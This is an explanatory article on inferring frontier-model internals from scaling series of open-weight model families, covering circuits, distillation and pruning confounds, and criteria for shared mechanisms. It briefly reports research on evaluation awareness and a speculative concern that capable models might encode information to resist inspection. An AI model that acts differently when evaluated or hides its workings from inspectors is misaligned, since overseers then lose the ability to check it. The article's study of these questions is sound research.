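# Using series of open models of different sizes to predict the inner workings of frontier AI models

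## The inference from small open models to frontier models

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Applying it to a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, requires access to the model's parameters. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, usually keep the parameters secret. Other developers publish the parameters of their models, which are then called open-weight. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and read or change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text.

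Many open-weight models belong to a family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under the same name and generation. Interpretability researchers most often use the Pythia (EleutherAI), Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) and Llama (Meta) families. Size means the number of parameters, so a 9B model has nine billion. When researchers measure the same thing in the same way at three or more sizes of one family, the results form a scaling series. They can then try to extend its trend to models whose weights are not public.

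### Why researchers start small

Almost nobody outside the developers can examine a frontier model's internals. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model that gives users its internal states, and concluded that closed models cannot support mechanistic work. Open-weight models sometimes can, though some questions also require the training data or code. Safety evaluators have little more access than academics. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, where the evaluator sends in text and sees only the output, as typical of current third-party evaluations. Developers have a security reason to refuse further access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), access to activations makes it easier to reverse-engineer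 a model, perhaps including its weights, although on-site testing would lower that risk.

Open models are close to the frontier in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January; in October its *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Some open models are also very large, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Studying models of that size in detail takes a great deal of compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that training the tools for one fine-grained method can take thousands of GPU-hours on a 9B model, and they call such analysis of frontier models intractable for now. One reason, according to Sharkey, Chughtai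 and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that a popular way of decomposing activations requires a separate network for each layer of the model, typically with more parameters than the layer itself.

There is also a scientific case for studying small models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) compares them to model organisms, species that biologists study closely to learn things that hold for other species. Biologists can appeal to common descent when they apply a result from one species to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) asks what would justify the same inference between language models, and argues that the field has no coherent answer yet.

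### One sentence inside one small model

A reader would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 12 layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token. Layers change this vector only by adding their output to it, so a researcher can separate out what any one part of the model contributed. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes the information at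 each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

Wang and colleagues traced the choice of "Mary" to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads act at the second "John" and use information from the first to detect that the name is repeated. Others move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes another group, the name mover heads, attend less to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name. Together, these heads form a circuit, the term researchers use for a subset of a model's components and connections that does a particular job.

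Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component's output, while activation patching replaces it with the component's output on another input. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. When they ablated all the heads outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its original margin between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

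Unlike heads, which designers build into a model, features are learned. A feature is a direction or pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property. In the example, one feature might represent "this name has come up before". Models may have many more features than their vectors have dimensions, with directions that overlap slightly. This hypothesis, called superposition, would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

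Researchers separate overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used sparse features to look for signs of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong in the Mary-and-John task. A linear probe is simpler when the researcher already knows what to look for. It is a direction fitted on labelled examples, such as positions where a name is a repeat and positions where it is new, and then used to classify unseen activations. A high score means that the information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as ablation.

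### The inference in five steps

A researcher might try to infer whether a closed frontier model keeps track of names the way GPT-2 small does from a series of open models of different sizes.

1. Find a mechanism at one size, for instance the name mover heads.
2. Find the same mechanism at other sizes of the family.
3. Describe how it changes with size: how many heads it involves, how strong its effect is, how deep in the model it sits.
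4. Assume that the change continues past the largest size measured.
5. Conclude something about a larger, closed model.

The original finding may be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, they were surprised to find that the circuit still worked and the margin for "Mary" fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads had taken over the copying. A deliberate search for weak spots then found sets of heads whose removal made the margins of the circuit and the full model differ by as much as 87% of the original margin. Someone who tracked only the name movers across a model family could see them disappear and conclude that the mechanism was gone, even though the backup heads were still doing the copying. Explanations of other kinds of networks can be incomplete too. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, a kind of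 abstract arithmetic: a 2024 paper argued that the 2023 explanation of these networks was incomplete, and a 2025 paper found both explanations inadequate.

To find the same mechanism in a model of another size, researchers need a rule for what counts as the same. As Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so the third head of layer nine in one model need not correspond to the third head of layer nine in the next. Researchers have to match components by what they do or how they connect, and different criteria can give different answers. The answer can also depend on the choice of prompts. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a refusal direction (a feature tied to declining requests) and two probes across 110 pairs of models between 1B and 72B, using a map from one model's residual stream to the other's. How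 well these transferred depended on the prompts used to fit the map. A feature that seems to be missing from a larger model may therefore be missing only from the part of its activations that those prompts covered.

A trend with model size can also come from the measurement method. *LatentLens* (2026) measured how often its method could interpret the image tokens inside models that take both images and text. Two 7B models averaged 55–62%, while two models of 32B and 34B scored 33–35%, so the larger models seemed more opaque. In November 2026 an update rescaled each dimension of the activations by its own statistics, and the drops disappeared in the three models where the score had dipped most.

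*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a trend across 15 models and proposed using it to forecast larger ones. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested more sizes per family and found that the signal of evaluation awareness fell with size in Gemma 2 and went up and down in Qwen 2.5. Even a smooth trend within a family may partly reflect differences other than size, since developers do not always train every member the same way.

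The last step is to extend the prediction from a known family of models to a frontier model about which outsiders know very little. Sharkey and colleagues warn that future frontier models may use architectures unlike today's, and they leave open how far current findings generalise. The conclusion is also hard to check. Michaelov and colleagues stress that a commercial chatbot is a compound system, with hidden instructions, filters, web search and sometimes more than one model behind a single name. Whether or not the chatbot behaves as predicted from the series, a component other than the language model may be responsible.

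### Stable, sharpening, dissolving

As the models in a series get larger, a mechanism can follow one of three patterns. It is stable if it appears at every size in much the same form. It sharpens if it becomes stronger or cleaner. It dissolves if it spreads over many components, another mechanism replaces it, or researchers can no longer find it.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined how far the active SAE features of different sentences overlap in Gemma 3, and how script, language, meaning and wording each affect that overlap. At 1B, 12B and 27B alike, script affected the overlap more than language did, shared meaning raised it well above chance, and wording made little difference across the layers. Because the models have different numbers of layers, the paper compared them by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers.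 A result that stays the same across model sizes is the easiest to project to frontier models, because it requires no fitted curve, only the assumption that nothing new appears in larger models.

Trott's own experiment shows sharpening in heads that direct attention from each token to the one just before it, a simple operation that also supports the Mary-and-John circuit. Trott compared Pythia models with 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters, each trained from nine different random starting points. In larger models, this one-back attention began earlier in training, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The heads' position in the network was much less consistent, so whether the mechanism stayed the same depends on which property the researcher measures. One-back attention is a share of a head's total attention and cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must flatten somewhere. Four models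 of at most 410 million parameters provide little evidence of what happens at a thousand times that size.

The Mary-and-John task hints that a mechanism can dissolve as models grow, though the evidence is only a first look at one larger size. In GPT-2 medium, the next model up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output. Some of these heads didn't attend to either name in the expected way, which suggested something more complex than the name movers of GPT-2 small. Dissolving is the least informative result to extrapolate, because it suggests that a mechanism may be absent from a frontier model, but the series doesn't show what does the job there instead. Researchers may also fail to find a mechanism that is still present, since searching a larger model takes more resources and is usually less thorough.

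### Two expectations about larger models

Larger models are commonly expected to be harder to interpret. They have more components, and Barez and colleagues note that the computation behind a complex behaviour may be distributed across many of them and unfold over a long stretch of generated text. Interpretability tools also leave a lot out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with their reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. But the problem also occurs in small models. In GPT-2 small, similar substitutions reduced performance by 10% to 40%, depending on the data used to build the dictionary. The GPT-4 result is therefore stronger evidence that the tools are crude than that larger models are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues also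 raise the more speculative concern that sufficiently capable models could learn to encode information in ways that resist published methods of inspection.

The opposite expectation is that larger models have cleaner and more abstract structure, because a small model has to fit everything it learns into few dimensions and layers, while a larger one has room to represent things separately. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) makes this argument about languages, which compete for parameters in a small multilingual model. It tested a method that uses a model's internal handling of word fragments to choose new vocabulary items. In the Qwen3.5 family, the method saved more tokens as model size increased from 0.8B to 9B parameters, except at 4B, which the paper tentatively attributes to that model's tendency to produce reasoning text. This is modest support, since a method could work better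 on larger models for reasons other than cleaner internal structure.

A second argument for cleaner structure is convergence. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks come to represent the world in similar ways, and Trott takes it to predict more agreement among larger models with more training data. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the encodings also converge. They find decent support for the weak version but much less for the strong one, because the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile. If only the weak version holds, a series of small models might let us predict that a frontier model has heads that act as name movers, but a feature direction found in a small model would be of no direct use in the frontier model.

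Both expectations can be right at once. A larger model could represent "this name has come up before" more clearly than GPT-2 small does, yet use more attention heads, including more backup heads, to choose "Mary". As models grew, probes would then become more accurate while the circuit became harder to trace.

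## What changes besides size within a model family

A scaling series isolates the effect of size only if its models differ in nothing else. Commercial developers have little reason to build such a series. They want each model to perform as well as possible for its size, so they often use different training methods at different sizes.

The table below compares the main series. The figures come from the developers' own reports: *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) and the model card *Llama 3.2 1B*.

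| Series | Sizes | Training tokens (T = trillion) | Attention | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 0.3T at every size | Global; every head has its own keys and values | Pretraining only |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2T, 8T, 13T | Local and global layers alternate; 4, 8, 16 KV heads | 2B and 9B distilled, 27B from scratch; post-training |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2T, 4T, 12T, 14T | Five local layers to one global; grouped-query | All distilled; post-training |
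| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 18T dataset | Grouped-query; 2, 2, 2, 4, 8, 8, 8 KV heads | Pretraining; fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3 | Dense: 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B. MoE: 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | 36T at every size | Grouped-query; 8 KV heads (dense), 4 (MoE) | Pretraining; full post-training for 32B and 235B-A22B, distillation from them for the rest |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | 15.6T for 405B; corpus of about 15T | Grouped-query; 8 KV heads at every size | Pretraining; 405B helps to post-train the smaller two |
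| Llama 3.2 (text) | 1B, 3B | Up to 9T | Grouped-query | Pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled from 8B and 70B; post-training |

An attention head finds relevant earlier tokens by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. It then copies in the values of the tokens that match. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value (KV) head, which saves memory. Global attention covers the whole context, while local attention covers only a window of recent tokens (4,096 in Gemma 2, 1,024 in Gemma 3).

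Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use only some of their parameters for each token, while dense models use all of them. The name 30B-A3B, for example, describes an MoE model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

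### Pythia as a controlled experiment

Pythia is the closest thing to a controlled experiment because its designers put consistency ahead of performance. All eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, in the same order and in batches of the same size, so a difference in data cannot explain why a mechanism differs between the 410M and the 12B model. The text comes from the Pile, a public dataset, and anyone can reconstruct what a model was trained on at each step. Biderman and colleagues also published 154 checkpoints per model, snapshots saved during training.

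The checkpoints also show when a difference between sizes arises. Biderman and colleagues examined whether models answer questions better when the relevant terms are common in the training data. This correlation appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but stayed largely absent from the smaller ones. The threshold therefore depends on training time as well as size, which a researcher could not tell from the finished models alone. At step 60,000, the same comparison would have shown no effect of size.

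Even Pythia doesn't hold everything fixed. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The number of layers grows unevenly. Each size was also trained only once, so a difference caused by the random seed could be mistaken for an effect of size. And because every model was trained on the same amount of text, the 70M model got about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model only 25. In any series, when size changes, either the number of tokens or the number of tokens per parameter has to change too.

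Pythia is the best-controlled series, but it is also the least like current frontier models. Its largest model has 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 was trained on 120 times as much text. Pythia has had no post-training, so researchers can't use it to study how a mechanism such as the one for refusing requests changes with size in models trained as assistants.

### Small models that learn from large ones

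In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In distillation, a teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token, and a student model learns to match them. If the teacher and the student give token *x* the probabilities *P*<sub>T</sub> and *P*<sub>S</sub> after a context *c*, training minimises

−Σ<sub>x</sub> *P*<sub>T</sub>(*x* | *c*) log *P*<sub>S</sub>(*x* | *c*).

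Google trained the 2B and 9B models of Gemma 2 by distillation and the 27B model from scratch. The Gemma 2 report mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests that the 27B model was the teacher of the 9B model. If so, anyone comparing these two models is comparing a teacher with its student, not two models that learned independently.

Distillation makes a large difference to performance. In one of Google's tests, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7B model. Another test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A distilled model with 400 million parameters reached a perplexity of 17, the same as a 1B model trained from scratch, which is 2.5 times as large.

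Distillation could distort the trend in the Mary-and-John circuit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in models trained from scratch, the name mover heads supplied 20% of the preference for "Mary" at 2B, 40% at 9B and 60% at 27B. Now suppose that the two smaller models were instead distilled from the 27B model, and that this moved each of them halfway towards its internal structure. The measured shares would be 40%, 50% and 60%. The share would seem to grow by 10 points per step instead of 20, and a projection one step further would give 70% instead of 80%. If the students copied nearly all of the teacher's structure, the shares would be almost equal and the mechanism would look stable across sizes. Distillation could also hide a mechanism that dissolves with scale. If the 27B model spread the task over many heads and its students did too, no model in the series would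 contain the compact circuit that a small model would have learned on its own.

Whether students take over structure to this extent is uncertain. The formula compares only outputs, and a student could arrive at the same probabilities by a different computation. Better scores don't show that a student has acquired a larger model's methods, since *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even a weaker teacher can improve a stronger student, and that larger teachers do not always give better results. The influence may also differ between mechanisms. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports an uneven effect on abilities, which might extend to the circuits behind them. A direct test would be to train the same small model with and without a teacher and compare the circuits.

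Every Gemma 3 model was trained by distillation, so the training method doesn't change partway through the series. But this makes it harder to interpret why the pattern of feature overlap across scripts and languages stayed the same at 1B, 12B and 27B. Models of any size could learn this pattern, or it could be partly a result of distillation.

Pruning leaves less doubt about inheritance, because the small model starts out with parts of the large one. Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusting what was left. It then used the 8B and 70B models as teachers to recover lost performance. If an attention head does the same job in the 1B, 3B and 8B models, the two smaller models may have inherited it from the 8B model. The similarity is then weaker evidence about a frontier model that was trained separately. Pruning mostly makes mechanisms look more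 stable across sizes than they are, but it could also exaggerate a difference. If it removed backup heads, redundancy would appear to grow with size.

A series described as "Llama from 1B to 405B" joins two releases, Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B). *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, lists the 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B models together as Llama variants. Between 3B and 8B, the training method and the amount of training text change along with the size, so a bend in the trend at that point has no clear cause. The 11B and 90B models of Llama 3.2 add no new data points for text, because they are Llama 3.1 text models with added image components and Meta left the language parameters unchanged. Llama 3 8B and 70B, released in April 2024, are different models from the Llama 3.1 versions released in July, and only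 the July versions belong in a series with the 405B. A series drawn from Llama 3.1 alone therefore has three sizes, the minimum for a scaling series.

### Training length

Developers train small models on much more text per parameter than large ones. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens amount to 60,000 per parameter for the 0.6B model and about 1,100 for the 32B. The range is narrower in Gemma 3, from about 2,000 at 1B to 520 at 27B, because Google gave the larger models more text. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens come to roughly 1,900 per parameter for the 8B model and 39 for the 405B. Meta estimated from experiments that 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens would make the best use of the computing power it had for the largest model. It deliberately trained the smaller models on far more text than would make the best use of their training compute, because that makes them better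 for the computing power they need to run.

This can distort a trend in either direction. Extra training gives a small model time to form mechanisms it would otherwise lack, which reduces the differences between sizes. But it may also force the small model to fit more into each parameter. If its features then overlap more, features will look more distinct in the large models by comparison, and part of that apparent trend will come from the training schedule. Pythia has a different bias. Its 12B model was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, so it may lack a mechanism only because training stopped too early.

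Pythia's checkpoints make it possible to partly correct for differences in training tokens per parameter. Researchers can compare the 1.4B model's checkpoint at about 35 billion tokens with the finished 12B model, since both were trained on about 25 tokens per parameter. The match isn't perfect, because the smaller model's learning rate was still high then and its parameters had not settled.

The same training data can also have different effects at different sizes. In an experiment with Llama 3, Meta ended pretraining with examples from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks. The 8B model's scores on those benchmarks rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, while the 405B model hardly improved. If a whole family went through a similar final stage, the small models could learn a mathematical circuit that the larger ones had already learned from general text, which would hide a real difference between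 sizes.

### Shape and post-training

Models also change shape as they grow. Pythia's 410M model has 24 layers, its 1B model has 16, and its 1.4B model has 24. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, fewer than the 36 of the 3B model. The dense Qwen3 models grow unevenly in depth. The 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, and the number jumps from 40 at 14B to 64 at 32B. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* calls these models a "smooth continuum of sizes" that is well suited to studying scaling, which is fairly accurate for their parameter counts but not for their depth.

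Because the number of layers changes unevenly with model size, a mechanism's relative depth can show a trend even when the mechanism has not changed. If a mechanism always finishes at layer 8, its relative depth is 0.33 in Pythia 410M, 0.5 in the 1B model and 0.33 again in the 1.4B. In Qwen3, it would seem to happen earlier in larger models, moving from 0.20 at 14B to 0.125 at 32B. A few pairs of models help to separate the effects of depth and width. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have equally wide residual streams but different numbers of layers. Pythia 410M and 1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, but the 1.4B's residual stream is twice as wide.

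The proportions within a layer also vary. In Gemma 2, the feedforward dimension, which sets the width of the MLPs, is 8 times the width of the residual stream at 2B and 9B but 16 times at 27B. Neurons that respond to a single property might be more common in the 27B model for that reason alone. Llama 3.1 has eight KV heads at every size, but the number of attention heads per KV head rises from 4 in the 8B model to 8 in the 70B and 16 in the 405B. Heads that share keys and values may resemble each other more, which would make circuits seem more redundant in larger models. Gemma 2 avoids this problem because it has two attention heads per KV head at every size.

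Post-training can also differ between sizes. Alibaba post-trained Qwen3's 32B and 235B-A22B models in four stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. It trained the dense models up to 14B and the 30B-A3B to imitate the outputs of those two larger models instead. A feature linked to reasoning might look alike from 0.6B to 14B because these models had similar teachers, then change at 32B because of reinforcement learning. Researchers could mistake that change for a sudden threshold in size.

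Researchers can avoid differences in post-training by using base models, which are the versions from before post-training. But the base version of Gemma 2 2B is still distilled. Frontier models have also had extensive post-training, so a series of base models has fewer differences besides size but is less like the frontier models.

### Choosing a measure of size

Even for dense models, the number of parameters depends on whether the count includes the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. In Pythia, the total grows about 170-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the number outside the embeddings grows about 600-fold. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the non-embedding count for most analyses. A mechanism that strengthens steadily across the series will have a gentler slope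 when plotted against that count than against the total.

MoE models make the choice harder. Each layer has many smaller networks, called experts, instead of a single MLP, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3's MoE models have 128 experts per layer and use eight at a time. The total number of parameters limits what the model can store, while the active number reflects how much computation it spends on a token. Neither number is equivalent to the size of a dense model. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the MoE models match dense models while using about a fifth as many active parameters. By that rule, 30B-A3B, which has 30B total parameters and 3B active ones, performs like a dense model of about 15B. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a 35B-A3B model and a dense 27B model tied in two successive Qwen generations,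 each solving 1 of 12 hard runs in Qwen3.5 and 4 of 12 in Qwen3.6. The sample is small, but it also shows how much performance can change between generations at the same size.

For someone studying features, the width of the residual stream may matter more than either parameter count, and a larger model can have a narrower stream. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists 60 layers and a width of 4,096, while Qwen reports 64 layers and a width of 5,120 for the dense 27B model. The largest model in the family therefore has less room for separate directions in its residual stream than a model with about a fifteenth of its parameters.

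This problem is hard to avoid in newer families. Qwen (2026) released Qwen3.5 in three batches, and every model above 27B is an MoE, so a series that covers the whole range changes architecture partway up. In *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smallest model has 5B parameters, of which 2.3B count as "effective", the 12B handles images and sound differently from the others, and the next model below the dense 31B is a 26B MoE. Qwen4 is even less useful for this at present. Alibaba released the weights of a 35B-A3B model in December 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026) but not those of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

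Dense and MoE models can be compared by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which agrees with Meta's figure. But compute can put models in a misleading order. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists two MoE models with 17B active parameters each: Scout, with 109B total parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens, and Maverick, with 400B and about 22 trillion. Scout used nearly twice the compute, but its base version scored 78.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Maverick's scored 85.2. If these models were ordered by compute, a mechanism that strengthens with ability would seem to weaken with scale.

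A model's training compute also doesn't include what it gets from other models. Training Llama 3.2 3B took at most 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, but Meta pruned it from an 8B model whose training had already taken about four times as many.

Comparing models by loss, their average error in predicting the next token of a test text, avoids much of this bookkeeping because loss reflects the combined effect of size, data, distillation and architecture. Google's distilled 400M model would sit next to the 1B model trained from scratch, which performs similarly. But models with different tokenizers need a common unit, such as error per character. Models with equal loss may also work differently inside, so comparing by loss accounts for a distilled model's better performance but not for any structure it took over from its teacher. Outsiders also can't measure a closed model's loss without access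 to the probabilities it gives each token.

Compute and loss can be used together. To forecast how well the 405B model would do on a science benchmark, Meta first related compute to the model's error on the correct answers, using small models trained for the purpose with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations. It then related that error to accuracy, adding data from the older Llama 2 models. The forecast spanned a factor of 3,800 in compute and was only slightly too low. A researcher could forecast the strength of a mechanism the same way, by relating compute to loss and loss to strength. For models that already exist, loss is usually the better axis, because researchers using it need to assume the least about how the models were made. Compute is more useful for forecasting, since a developer can know it before training starts. When a trend appears on one axis and reverses on the other, the cause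 is probably something other than size.

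## How to tell whether two models of different size share a mechanism

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 in 80 layers. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers need other criteria to decide which heads, if any, do the same thing in both models.

### Five criteria, from weak to strong

Matching behaviour is the weakest criterion for a shared mechanism. A small and a large model may both complete the same sentence with "Mary" but compute the answer differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models repeated text in much the same way through quite different internal computations.

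Being able to decode the same information from both models, for instance with a linear probe for whether a name is a repeat, is only a slightly stronger criterion, because a model that reliably answers "Mary" almost certainly represents the repetition somewhere. The probe may also score higher in the larger model even if both models represent the repetition equally well, because a wider residual stream gives the probe more inputs.

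Researchers can also check whether the mechanism is at the same relative depth in both models. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found the most important head for the Mary-and-John task in layer 8 of 12 in Pythia 160M, layer 12 of 24 in the 1.4B model and layer 16 of 32 in the 6.9B model. The head's layer number increases with model size, but its relative depth does not. A match in depth is weak evidence on its own, since many unrelated mechanisms share a layer.

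Finding the same types of component in both models is more informative. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) identified two types of attention head in six Pythia models, using tests that ignore a head's number and layer. Retrieval heads attend in the pattern the task requires, such as from the end of the sentence to the correct name. Copy-suppression heads attend to a name that the model is already about to predict and lower its score. The same tests work at 410M and 12B parameters. But two heads of the same type may compute different things. Makou and colleagues cite evidence that a name mover head can keep its role while carrying different internal signals when the sentence template changes.

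The strongest criterion is that both models respond to interventions as the same algorithm predicts. Suppose the algorithm is "find the repeated name, then output the other one". A researcher runs a model on the usual sentence and on a version where Mary gives the drink to John, then takes the activations that supposedly represent the repeated name in the second sentence and inserts them into the first. If the algorithm is right, the model should now answer "John". The researcher can do this in a small and a large model, at locations found separately in each, without matching any heads. But passing the test doesn't rule out other algorithms. Makou and colleagues report that several different algorithms can pass such tests in toy networks, and that their number grows quickly with the size of the network.

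Researchers may also be able to avoid matching components by hand. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues train a single set of features on two models together and measure how much of a circuit the models share. So far they have done this for vision models.

### Trott's five axes

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. No two brains are the same, but researchers can still compare cells by their genes, connections and firing patterns. Trott's framework proposes five "axes of correspondence" for mechanisms in language models:

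- Functional: the components do the same job, so removing them changes behaviour in a similar way.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they sit at a similar depth, absolute or relative.
- Relational: they connect to other components in similar ways. Name mover heads, for example, depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar geometric structures in the parameters or activations.

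Trott considers only the functional axis necessary. Agreement on the other axes makes it more plausible that two mechanisms are the same, and disagreement can show what differs between the models. The best candidates so far for a shared mechanism are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. They meet the same functional definition in models of various sizes, appear at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and by definition work together with heads that attend to the previous token.

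The study of one-back heads tests the developmental and positional axes. For a head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, Trott calculated

*R*<sub>h</sub> = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σ<sub>i=2…n</sub> *A*<sub>h</sub>(*i*, *i* − 1),

where *A*<sub>h</sub>(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that the head directs from token *i* to the token before it.

One-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve that depends only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The score curves of two models correlated at 0.99 on average if the models were the same size and at 0.95 if they weren't. But in the 14M model, which has six layers, the one-back heads formed in layer 3 with some random seeds and in layer 4 with others. Since position can vary even between retrained copies of one model, a difference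 in position between two sizes is weak evidence about whether they share a mechanism.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of shared mechanisms. Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't intervene on them, so the one axis the framework treats as necessary remains untested. Larger models may also have a higher peak partly because they have more heads. The peak is the highest score any head reaches, and Pythia 410M has 384 heads while Pythia 14M has 24. The larger model would probably have a higher peak even if its heads were no more specialised overall.

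### Different circuits that do the same job

Researchers often compare two circuits by how many components they share, and take low overlap as a sign of different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues tested this inside single models, where every component can be compared with itself. They gave five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. An automated method called ACDC then goes through the connections between components and removes each one that barely affects the output. The remaining connections form the circuit.

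The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from relatively rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each of the five models yielded 75 circuits. In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, meaning that 37% of the connections found in either circuit were in both. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39, so the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

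The differences between circuits had little effect on what they could do. Makou and colleagues took the connections that ACDC found for only one band and added them to the connections common to all five conditions. The added connections helped with the other bands almost as much as with their own (81% as much in the 70M model and 97% in the 1.4B model), which suggests they were not very specialised. They also took the residual stream at the final position of one sequence and inserted it into a sequence from another band. In the models with at least 160M parameters, the output switched to the first sequence's target at least 94% of the time. The circuits probably differ because several routes can carry the same information, ACDC needs to keep only some of them, and small differences in the input can decide which ones it keeps.

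These tests are useful only if they can detect a real difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of the models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits for copying and recall overlapped by 0.21, and the parts specific to one task gave no benefit on the other.

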